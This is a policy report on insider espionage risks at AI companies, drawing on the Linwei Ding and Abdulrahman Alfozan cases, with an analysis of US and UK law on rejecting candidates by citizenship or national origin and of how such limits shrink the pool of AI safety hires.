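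In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, had refused to dismiss the charges, ruling that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

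Even under this broad definition, Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the months of the uploads, that he would benefit the Chinese government. He threw out the seven espionage convictions in August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

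Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai and said he wanted to help China match the best computing infrastructure abroad. But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads stopped, which may be why the application was not enough to sustain the espionage counts. In June the judge had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

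The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to Ding. The sanctions do not restore the espionage convictions.

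### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with degrees from MIT and Berkeley, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025, according to The National's *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'* (2026). Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* cites his lawyers as saying he had been a permanent resident since 2020. He denies wrongdoing and has not yet stood trial.

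Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

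Prosecutors later said they found hundreds of audio files on the former OpenAI engineer's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. They also found a photograph of a confidential document with the terms of a partnership with another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). OpenAI believes the recorder it found had been in place only since about 28 September, so the earlier recordings probably came from another device. Investigators found photographs on his phone of at least one other hidden recorder, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

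Prosecutors also describe close contact between Alfozan and Saudi officials. A member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI project, and he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He allegedly used Codex, an OpenAI software tool, to look for information about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry while he was in touch with the minister, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

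The engineer has not been charged with espionage. In October prosecutors left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both, according to AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. In mid-November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November a judge granted him bail and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." But at the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, so more charges are possible. The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence wants a later date, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

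Alfozan's lawyers say he has no covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overcurious tinkerer. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had seen no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

### Whether any check would have stopped the hires

The table applies the five checks to each man and adds what an employer could have noticed after hiring him.

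| Check | Ding, hired in 2019 | Alfozan, hired in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to work | Not an obstacle | Not an obstacle |
| Government nationality rule | Would have excluded him, but does not bind private employers | Same |
| Security clearance | Ineligible as a non-citizen, but the job presumably needed none | Same |
| Export licence | Possibly needed for some technology until his green card in 2021 | Not needed |
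| Employer's vetting before hiring | Little to find, as his known ties to Chinese companies date from 2022 | Perhaps contact with the royal family, if it began before July 2025 |
| Employer's checks after hiring | Long stay in China, outside businesses, uploads to a personal account | Contact with Saudi officials, searches about Saudi meetings, a hidden recorder |

A citizenship check is the only one that would clearly have kept out either Ding or Alfozan, and private companies don't have to apply one. Hiring only U.S. citizens, as the federal rule requires, would have excluded both men. A ban on Chinese citizens alone would have excluded Ding but not Alfozan.

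Export law is no better suited to the purpose. Ding was probably on a work visa in 2019, like applicant A, so Google might have needed a licence to show him controlled technology. By the time of the thefts he had a green card, like applicant B, so the company could lawfully show him all of it. Alfozan was in applicant B's position from his first day at OpenAI. His interview for US citizenship was scheduled for 6 November, four weeks after his arrest, so he could soon have met a citizens-only rule too.

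A thorough background check on Ding in 2019 would have found a Chinese software engineer with experience at several Silicon Valley companies. Nothing made public suggests that he planned to steal at that point, so his case is an argument for checks during employment. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, if his job had been sensitive enough, Ding would have had to declare his five months in China and his talks with the start-up, or lie about them. Someone prepared to fake his presence in the office might well have lied, but the employer could then have checked his answers against airline bookings or login records.

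Vetting is meant to find contacts like the ones Alfozan is alleged to have had. Prosecutors say he exchanged messages with the royal "throughout 2025 and 2026", which could include the months before OpenAI hired him. But many Saudi professionals abroad presumably know officials at home, and a job offer from a Saudi AI project is not evidence of spying. If OpenAI had known all about the messages but not about the recorder, it would have had to decide whether to lose an engineer over a possible conflict of interest. It caught him through a search of the room, which the Financial Times calls a routine check, according to Antena 3.

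### What companies do to protect themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited from American intelligence agencies. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), most public information about this comes from the Financial Times, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans.

OpenAI has hired staff from the CIA. Aristedes Mahairas, its head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. The company has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separates public meeting rooms from private ones, with different access rules for each. It is unclear how much of this was in place before staff found the recorder.

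Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park, California, that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Anthropic has recruited former intelligence officers for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. In 2025 it also set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The company told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. That description omits details useful to applicants, such as whether having parents in China would count against them and whether they could ask for a review if rejected.

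Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more such attempts. It also warned that competitors or state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join.

Companies usually list every risk they can think of in such filings to protect themselves if investors later sue. The warning about pressure on staff could be such a precaution. The statement about false identities is stronger because it describes something that has already happened, although Constantin does not say how many attempts there were or whether any succeeded.

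Any policy based on nationality is vulnerable to applicants with false identities. If an employer is less careful with applicants who show a US passport, an impostor claiming to be American would get less scrutiny than an honest applicant from Shanghai. Verifying candidates' identities helps against impostors from any country.

Ding and Alfozan both worked under their real names. Some threats don't involve dishonest staff. Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The New York Times recently reported that US intelligence agencies considered an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in contact with her. According to Mint, Nvidia says that its dealings with Megaspeed were normal and that such customers receive no sensitive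 information. Background checks on new recruits don't protect against such approaches, which can target staff of any nationality.

### Security levels for companies and for jobs

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* rates a company's overall defences from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5 (SL5) according to the attackers they can withstand. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, sets out how a company could reach SL5 and separately grades individual jobs on its own five-level scale. A company could therefore meet SL5 while most of its employees held jobs graded level 1 or 2.

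Nevo, who helped write the RAND report, says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that SL2 protects a company from professional criminals looking for an easy target, but not from organised cybercrime groups or insiders. SL5 is intended to stop the most capable states. A company therefore needs to be above SL2 before it can expect its defences to hold against a dishonest employee.

Companies had promised little of this when Nevo wrote. Google DeepMind planned to go no further than SL2, even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for its most dangerous models. Nevo assessed safety frameworks from 2025, so the criticism may no longer apply. The measures Constantin describes suggest that companies now take the risk from insiders more seriously, but they do not show which security level any company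 has reached.

RAND's list of ways to attack an AI company includes planting a hostile intelligence service's candidate in a job, bribing an employee and extorting one. Vetting before hiring is aimed mainly at planted candidates. It can also find debts or family ties that would make bribery or extortion easier, but only checks during employment can find those that arise later.

Nevo wants two US agencies to jointly help design the screening: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people for clearances. Congress might need to change employment law to allow the screening. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent because its rules require background checks on people with access to nuclear plants.

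The SL5 draft sets stricter checks for staff with more access, but this does not help when someone gains access that the company never gave them. Alfozan was on the product team and had no access to executive meetings, so under the draft he would probably have held one of the less sensitive jobs and faced lighter checks. Prosecutors say he nevertheless recorded some of the company's most confidential discussions. Locked rooms and regular searches for recording devices help protect against this kind of spying.

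### Which safety roles give the most sensitive access

An interpretability researcher who could copy the model weights could steal the whole product at once. The company can reduce that risk without relying on the researcher's character. Nevo recommends letting people work on weights through a controlled interface that limits how much data can leave, and preventing anyone from altering a model alone. For work that needs more freedom, the company could use computers with no connection to outside networks, so a researcher could not upload files from them as Ding did.

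These controls work best for weights, which are very large files, and are much less useful for protecting ideas. Ding took documents, and Alfozan allegedly recorded conversations. An alignment researcher who learns how a company trained its latest model can remember the important parts and describe them later without copying any files.

Security engineers also hold some of the most sensitive jobs. They maintain the controls on everyone else, so one who wanted to steal model weights would know where the gaps were. Members of an insider-risk team can read their colleagues' activity records and know what triggers an investigation, so they need at least as much vetting as the people they watch.

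Red-teamers who test unreleased models for weapons knowledge could take notes or photograph the screen, so a company has to trust them even if it tightly controls their computers. People who study deception or honesty in released models pose far less risk, and much of what they know will be published anyway.

Policy staff often get little attention in these discussions because they write no code, but some of them attend meetings about government testing, release dates and security problems. The room where Alfozan allegedly hid a recorder behind the television hosted such meetings, including one with government officials around the time of the recording. A safety policy adviser with no technical access could have learned as much by attending as the recorder captured.

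### Whether companies screen by nationality

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology as "a matter of national importance". As Constantin reports them, neither that statement nor Anthropic's mentions nationality, so an applicant from China or Saudi Arabia cannot tell from them whether citizenship affects the companies' vetting.

Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI is open to hiring foreigners. Its chief strategy officer defended international hiring in June, and the company employed Alfozan as an engineer on $385,000 a year plus a grant of $2.2 million in shares. Antena 3, citing the Financial Times, describes him as OpenAI's only Saudi employee. This could mean that OpenAI is cautious about Saudi applicants, or equally that few applied.

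Nationality can affect a candidate's chances even at a company with no policy on it. Export law may lead an employer to keep a Chinese engineer on a work visa off weapons tests. A team that does little else has an obvious reason to prefer someone else, and outsiders could not easily distinguish this from a refusal to hire Chinese staff.

Some campaigners want more scrutiny of foreign staff. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital after Alfozan's arrest that a spy can learn a company's plans and partners without stealing a model. She is right about the method, since neither Ding's case nor Alfozan's involved the theft of model weights. But excluding green-card holders like them would go further than export law requires, and American employment law restricts such exclusions.

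## What employment law allows an employer to refuse

Two federal laws limit when an American company can reject a candidate because of citizenship or foreign origins. The Immigration and Nationality Act (INA) restricts discrimination by citizenship status, such as being a citizen, permanent resident or visa holder. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by national origin, meaning where a person or their family comes from. The laws protect different people, so refusing to hire someone can be legal under one and illegal under the other.

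| | Citizenship status (INA) | National origin (Title VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Four or more employees | Fifteen or more employees |
| People protected | US citizens and nationals, refugees, asylees, recent permanent residents | All employees and applicants in the US |
| Decisions covered | Hiring, firing, recruitment for a fee | Those, plus pay, assignments, promotion and other terms |
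| Security exception | A law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship | The person has not met a requirement of a government security programme |
| Enforcer | Justice Department | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) |

The INA also prohibits national-origin discrimination by employers too small for Title VII, so an independent evaluator with ten staff cannot ignore the issue.

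### Citizenship status

Congress banned citizenship-status discrimination by employers in 1986. Under the U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, permanent residents lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which for most people means about five and a half years after getting a green card. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese researcher who wants to keep her Chinese passport may have to give up the protection.

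This ban does not protect people on temporary work visas, so an employer may refuse to hire any of them because of their status. The Justice Department (2018) accepts that employers may generally ask applicants whether they have the right to work and whether they will need sponsorship.

An employer may also prefer a citizen to a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified, and may insist on citizenship where a law or government contract requires it. An AI company could rely on the contract exception if an agency hired it to test models against classified intelligence and required cleared staff. The exception would presumably cover only the jobs that the contract affects.

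Under the U.S. Code (2020), a rejected applicant has 180 days to file a charge with the Justice Department, which then has 120 days to decide whether to bring a case. If the department does not act on a charge of deliberate discrimination, the applicant can go to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within a government department. The judge can order the company to hire the applicant with back pay. The statute sets the penalty for a first offence at $250 to $2,000 for each victim, though inflation adjustments have since raised those amounts.

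Penalties for export violations are far larger than those for hiring discrimination. The lawyer Upadhyay (2026) writes in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that civil fines can reach about $374,000 for each violation of the EAR and more than $1.2 million under ITAR. A company that fears both kinds of penalty has a financial reason to exclude too many people rather than too few.

### National origin

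Title VII protects visa holders as well as citizens. The EEOC's 2016 guidance, which is still in effect according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*, lists China as an example of a place of origin. The protection against national origin discrimination also covers people whose origin the employer has guessed wrongly and people mistreated because of the origin of a spouse or child.

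Citizenship alone does not count as national origin. Federal regulations in the EEOC's *Citizenship requirements* (2014), which cite the 1973 Supreme Court case *Espinoza v. Farah*, prohibit a citizenship rule only when its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A company that refuses every applicant on a work visa probably does not discriminate by origin, because it treats them all alike. Refusing only the Chinese applicants among them looks much more like discrimination by origin, even though it excludes fewer people.

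Under *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as reproduced by the EEOC, an applicant needs to show only that national origin was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other reasons. A neutral rule can also break the law if it disadvantages one group much more than others and the employer cannot show that the job and the business require it. A ban on staff with close relatives in countries under a US arms embargo would disproportionately affect Chinese applicants, so the employer would have to justify it for the job in question.

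Title VII's national-security exception applies if the job, or the building where the person would work, is subject to a security requirement under a programme based on a federal statute or executive order, and the person has not met that requirement. Security clearance is the obvious example. The EEOC's legal staff also considered a State Department requirement that courier companies use only US citizens to handle passports (EEOC, 2004). They wrote that a company obeying such a rule does not violate Title VII if a statute or executive order imposes the rule in the interest of national security. Their letter was informal advice and does not bind the commission.

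An AI company's own vetting does not qualify for this exception, however serious the threat of espionage. Vetting done with government help under the June 2026 memorandum might not qualify either, because the partnerships are voluntary and an intelligence agency's recommendation is not a requirement.

### Adverts that blame export controls

Export law does not oblige employers to hire citizens, though some assume it does. An advert for "US citizens only, because of export controls" excludes permanent residents, refugees and asylees, who are US persons and need no licence. The INA's exception does not apply, because the export codes contain no hiring requirements, according to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024).

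Employers have made this mistake repeatedly. The Justice Department found that Setpoint Systems, an engineering company in Utah, hired only citizens for professional jobs from 2015 to 2017 because it misunderstood ITAR. The department also announced a settlement concerning ITAR in which the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to offer lost wages to three people.

Adding green-card holders to the advert does not solve the problem, because it still excludes refugees and asylees. Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 over adverts limited to citizens and green-card holders, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Settles with Honda Aircraft on Discrimination Claim Related to Export Controls*. American CyberSystems, a staffing company in Georgia, also settled over an advert with the same limit, for a job involving material covered by both export codes. The Justice Department did not announce the size of that company's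 penalty.

General Motors paid $365,000 in April 2023 to settle a Justice Department case over how it checked non-citizen recruits' documents. Until at least September 2021 it made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, although their green cards already proved that they needed no export licence. For almost two years it also combined its export check with the I-9 form, which employers use to confirm the right to work. New recruits may choose which documents to show for that form, but General Motors demanded particular ones from non-citizens.

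The department advises employers to run the two checks separately, ask about export status only for jobs that involve controlled items, and tell workers in those jobs why they are asking.

The department's advice on visa holders is stricter than the statute. The department tells employers not to use the export codes to limit jobs by any immigration status, but the INA would probably allow an advert open to all US persons and nobody else. One law firm, in an article on JD Supra, took the 2023 edition to mean that employers should allow reasonable time to get a licence for a foreign candidate. The 2024 revision contains no such instruction.

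The Justice Department's largest case of this kind ended without a ruling on the facts. In 2023 the department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had cited export law to exclude refugees and asylees from jobs ranging from rocket engineer to dishwasher. SpaceX won an injunction by arguing that the system of administrative law judges was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025) records that the department dropped the case in February 2025 and asked for a dismissal that would prevent it from suing again on the same claims.

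Enforcement has since concentrated on employers that favour foreigners. In 2025 the Justice Department relaunched an initiative to protect American workers. Its *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement* announces the initiative's eighth settlement, over an AI-written advert that sought only visa holders. Compunnel, a technology company in New Jersey, agreed to a $313,420 settlement over similar adverts in April 2026, according to New India Abroad's *US secures $313K settlement over bias against American workers in job ads*. Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination* notes that the EEOC has also removed a section on citizenship discrimination from its national origin web page.

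The INA protects a Chinese green-card holder as much as it did in 2023, but she has less reason to expect the government to take up her case. She could still file a case herself, though an employer might try to delay it with the constitutional argument SpaceX used.

### California's rules on background reports

California, where most leading American AI companies have their headquarters, regulates how employers investigate candidates. Under its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that uses a background report from an outside firm must tell the candidate in writing what the investigation will cover, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy, according to Just Security.

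Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. A spy who read one would learn which contacts had attracted attention and could invent explanations for them. But the right to a copy also lets honest candidates correct errors, and investigators can easily confuse two Chinese people whose names are spelled the same in English. Just Security does not cite a case in which the law stopped a check.

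A company might avoid the duties that Just Security describes by having its own security staff make the enquiries, since those duties apply only when the report comes from outside the company. Anthropic, which has recruited former intelligence officers, could probably make its own enquiries more easily than a small non-profit evaluator.

Just Security proposes two ways round the problem. Federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about the candidate's access. Alternatively, Congress could override California's procedures, and similar ones in other states, for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

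The first proposal would give a rejected candidate little to challenge, whereas an applicant denied American security clearance gets written reasons. Neither proposal would change Title VII, so the company would still have to defend refusing someone because of where their family came from.

### The British rule

Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats both nationality and origin as part of race, so a London AI company that rejected candidates for being Chinese citizens would be discriminating by race. The Act lets the government restrict Crown employment by nationality, birth, descent or residence, which allows the civil service, including AISI, to apply its nationality rules. It also permits proportionate acts to safeguard national security. The Alan Turing Institute is not a government department, so it may be relying on this national-security exception when it asks candidates for defence work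 where they were born.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 has no exception for American export law. If an American company's London office kept a Chinese engineer away from controlled technology to avoid a deemed reexport, it could comply with US rules and still face a discrimination claim.

### Refusing A, B and D for a weapons-testing job

Suppose a large San Francisco company is hiring for the kind of chemical-weapons test described earlier, in which the tester reads an unreleased model's raw answers. The company has no government contract for the work. Applicants A, B and D are well qualified, but the head of security wants to refuse all three.

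A, the Chinese citizen on a work visa, is the easiest to refuse. The INA doesn't protect A from citizenship-status discrimination, so the company could probably limit the role to US persons. Sponsoring A would also require the company to take a position on export control. Upadhyay explains that an employer petitioning for an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, must certify either that it needs no export licence for the worker or that it will get one before giving the worker access to controlled technology. That is difficult to certify honestly when nobody knows what the model will reveal.

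The company's reasons still matter. If it rejected A and then hired a French chemist on the same kind of visa, A could claim discrimination by national origin. The company would answer that ITAR's licensing policy rules out Chinese citizens but not French ones. This is a reasonable defence because it depends on citizenship, though no court appears to have tested it in a case about AI models. The defence would be weaker if the company rejected a French chemist who was born a Chinese citizen. ITAR counts her former citizenship, but she now holds the same passport as her French colleagues, and what still distinguishes her from them is close to national origin.

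B, the Chinese citizen with a green card, has a much stronger claim. B can read every answer without a licence, and no law or contract requires a citizen for this job. The company could choose an equally qualified citizen, but it could not reject B in favour of a less qualified one because of B's status. If B has held the green card for six years and never applied for citizenship, the INA no longer protects B from a citizens-only rule. B would then have to rely on Title VII and show that the rule's purpose or effect was to discriminate by national origin.

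D, the US citizen born in China, would also rely on Title VII. Refusing D because of birthplace would be illegal, so the head of security would probably cite D's parents in China instead. The company could argue that it asks every candidate about relatives abroad and that its concern is coercion, not ancestry. D could reply that the policy mainly excludes people of Chinese origin, and that the company could protect the answers in other ways, such as having testers work in pairs on computers that cannot send data out. The government can deny D a clearance because of those parents, but a private employer has no such power under Title VII. The company would have a stronger defense if D had done something wrong, such as hiding a foreign contact on a questionnaire that all candidates for the role complete.

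The answers would change if an agency hired the company to compare the model's output with classified assessments of chemical weapons. The job would then require clearance, and the company could lawfully reject A and B because neither is a citizen. Officials, not the company, would decide whether D's parents were a reason to deny D clearance.

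## How many candidates the limits exclude, and at what cost

Employment law stops private companies from restricting most jobs to US citizens, but CAISI can still require citizenship, and export law can keep a Chinese engineer out of a weapons test. How much these limits hurt hiring depends on how many of the good candidates are foreign. The main counts cover all AI researchers without separating out those who work on safety. Most of them also classify researchers by where they studied, while the legal checks depend on citizenship or immigration status.

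### Counts of AI researchers by origin

Just Security writes that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but the study used papers from 2010 to 2021. It listed the 100 US-based authors with the most AI papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines the two. The lists overlapped, so they included 217 people, of whom at least 152 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China and 14 from India.

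CSET counted researchers as foreign if they were born, went to high school or took any degree abroad, so an American with a master's from Oxford would be included. It did not record citizenship. Most of the foreign researchers were over 45 and had probably arrived before 2010, so many presumably have green cards or US passports by now. The 70% figure shows how much immigration has contributed to American AI research, but it probably overstates the share of leading researchers whom a citizens-only rule would exclude.

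Other counts cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's now-closed think tank, assigns each author to the country of their first degree. By that measure, China produced 29% of authors in 2019 and 47% in 2022. The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 conference, which had almost 4,000 authors, and found that 51% had earned their first degree in China and 12% in America.

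American employers mostly recruit from people already in the country, among whom the Chinese share is lower and has stopped growing. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* cites MacroPolo figures showing that 27% of authors at US institutions had a Chinese first degree in 2019 and 38% did in 2022. The Economist puts the 2025 share at about 35%, the same as the share with an American first degree.

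A first degree doesn't always show where a researcher is from. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who helped build OpenAI's video model Sora. He went to school in Nanjing but took his first degree at Berkeley, so this method would count him as American. NeurIPS authors are also an imperfect sample. The Economist points out that Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work at secretive companies and publish less.

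Figures for individual companies vary widely. The Economist found that 15% of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the list included marketing and design staff. According to a leaked list, half the researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence lab" were from China.

The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) comes closest to the legal categories because it counts people by citizenship. It reports that non-citizens earned nearly half of the AI-relevant PhDs from American universities. Some of them will have held green cards, so the share who were foreign persons under export law is smaller.

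| Count | Sample | Test of origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 217 leading authors at US institutions, 2010–2021 | Birth, high school or any degree abroad | 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated |
| MacroPolo | NeurIPS authors, 2022 | Country of first degree | 47% China; 38% China among those at US institutions |
| The Economist | Almost 4,000 NeurIPS authors, 2025 | Country of first degree | 51% China; about 35% China among those at US institutions |
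| White House | Graduates of US PhD programmes in AI-relevant fields, reported in 2025 | Citizenship | Nearly half non-citizens |

### Two doubtful figures

Just Security also attributes two less trustworthy figures to MacroPolo: that 38% of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences earned their first degree in China, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work in the United States.

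Both appear on a web page headed MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, "Version 3.0", which is on a different website from MacroPolo's own 2023 edition. The page lists more than 9,000 accepted papers from three conferences but only 4,622 researchers, which is hard to believe because The Economist found almost 4,000 authors on 600 papers. The same website has an article by Ma, Sheehan and Zwetsloot (2020), *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, which is dated June 2020 but includes results from 2024, so somebody has evidently altered it since MacroPolo first published it.

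The 38% figure from MacroPolo is mislabeled. It is the Chinese-educated share of top researchers at American institutions in 2022, as KrASIA also reports. If it described all researchers in 2024, China's share would have fallen from 47% in 2022 to 38% in 2024, then risen to 51% a year later.

The 72% figure conflicts with better sources. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 56% of the researchers with Chinese first degrees in the 2019 data were at American institutions and 37% were at Chinese ones. Matt Sheehan, its co-author, worked on the original tracker. According to The Economist, 68% were working in China by 2025, so at most a third could have been in the United States.

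Most Chinese-educated researchers are in China, and American limits affect them mainly by making a move to America less attractive. The 72% figure, which a July policy sheet by the National Security Policy Center (2026) repeats, is too misleading to rely on because it gives the impression that most of these researchers are already in America and only need to be allowed into the right jobs.

### Young researchers and the green-card queue

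A citizens-only rule affects people at the start of their careers most. Nearly half of new AI PhDs from American universities have not had the time to naturalise that established researchers have had.

How long a researcher remains excluded depends largely on the wait for a green card. CSET found that Chinese applicants in EB-2, a green-card category for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, waited about four years. Indian applicants whose cases officials reached in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years. The Cato Institute, a think tank, projected a 54-year wait for Indians who joined the EB-2 and EB-3 queues in 2018.

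Citizenship usually takes another five years. On the 2022 figures, applicant A, the Chinese citizen on a work visa, would be free of the deemed-export rule about four years after joining the queue and could apply to CAISI after about nine. If applicant C, the Indian citizen in London, moved to an American company, those waits would be at least 11 and 16 years. Although the nationality rule treats all foreigners alike, it keeps Indians out for much longer.

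### What a smaller pool costs an employer

Suppose 1,000 people apply to join a safety team and a citizens-only rule leaves 300 eligible. Assume that ability is normally distributed and independent of nationality, and that the employer measures it perfectly. About one applicant in six is more than one standard deviation above the average, and about one in 44 is more than two above it.

If the team is hiring one person, the rule lowers the quality of the best available applicant fairly little on average. The best of 1,000 applicants will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 300 about 2.9, because exceptional people are so rare that even a pool three times the size adds little at the top. Still, there is a 70% chance that the rule removed the best applicant.

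The rule lowers the average quality of hires more if the team is hiring 50 people. The average of the top slice of a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean, is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share of people above it. Hiring 50 out of 1,000 applicants means taking the top 5%. The cut-off is then 1.64, the curve's height there is 0.103, and dividing 0.103 by 0.05 gives an average of about 2.1. Hiring 50 out of the 300 citizens means taking the top sixth, which lowers the cut-off to 0.97 and the average to about 1.5. The last citizen hired would have ranked around 167th among all 1,000 applicants.

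Losing 700 of 1,000 applicants is a pessimistic assumption for an American employer, so the table repeats the calculation for applicant pools based on the counts above.

| Applicants left out of 1,000 | Who the limit removes | Best hire | Average of best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nobody | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 650 | Everyone with a Chinese first degree, at the 2025 share for US institutions | 3.1 | 1.9 |
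| 550 | All non-citizens, if they make up 45% of applicants | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 300 | All non-citizens, if they make up 70% of applicants | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 120 | Everyone without an American first degree, at the 2025 share for the whole world | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The second row overstates the effect of barring Chinese citizens, because some people with Chinese degrees have since become American citizens. The last row better fits an employer that would otherwise recruit worldwide, as UK AISI does for technical roles.

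None of the three assumptions holds in real hiring. Interviews and work tests measure ability imperfectly. If the correlation between scores and ability is 0.5, every figure in the table halves, and the loss from hiring 50 citizens falls from 0.6 of a standard deviation to 0.3. But people who were admitted to a foreign doctoral programme and then found an employer to sponsor them have already passed several rounds of selection. If that makes foreign applicants stronger on average, the loss is larger than the table shows. It is also larger if a few researchers are much better than a bell curve predicts.

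An employer can also look harder for citizens, and if it found 1,000 equally able ones, it would lose nothing. One well-known institute might manage that, but employers of safety staff could not all do it, because they would be competing for the same people.

Citizenship limits lower the expected quality of hires more for specialist posts. If only ten applicants know enough chemistry to judge whether a model's weapons advice would work, and three of them are citizens, the expected best hire falls from about 1.5 standard deviations above the specialists' average to 0.8. That drop is twice as large as for a single hire from the pool of 1,000. Export control and clearance requirements are also most likely to apply to these posts.

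### Scientists after the China Initiative

The calculation treats the pool of candidates as fixed, but limits can also change who applies. The best evidence comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage and ended, at least in name, in early 2022. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), officials investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen, mostly for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. The Initiative barred no one from a job and affected other scientists mainly through fear.

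The case of Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, did much to spread that fear. Police arrested him in January 2021, and his laboratory closed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

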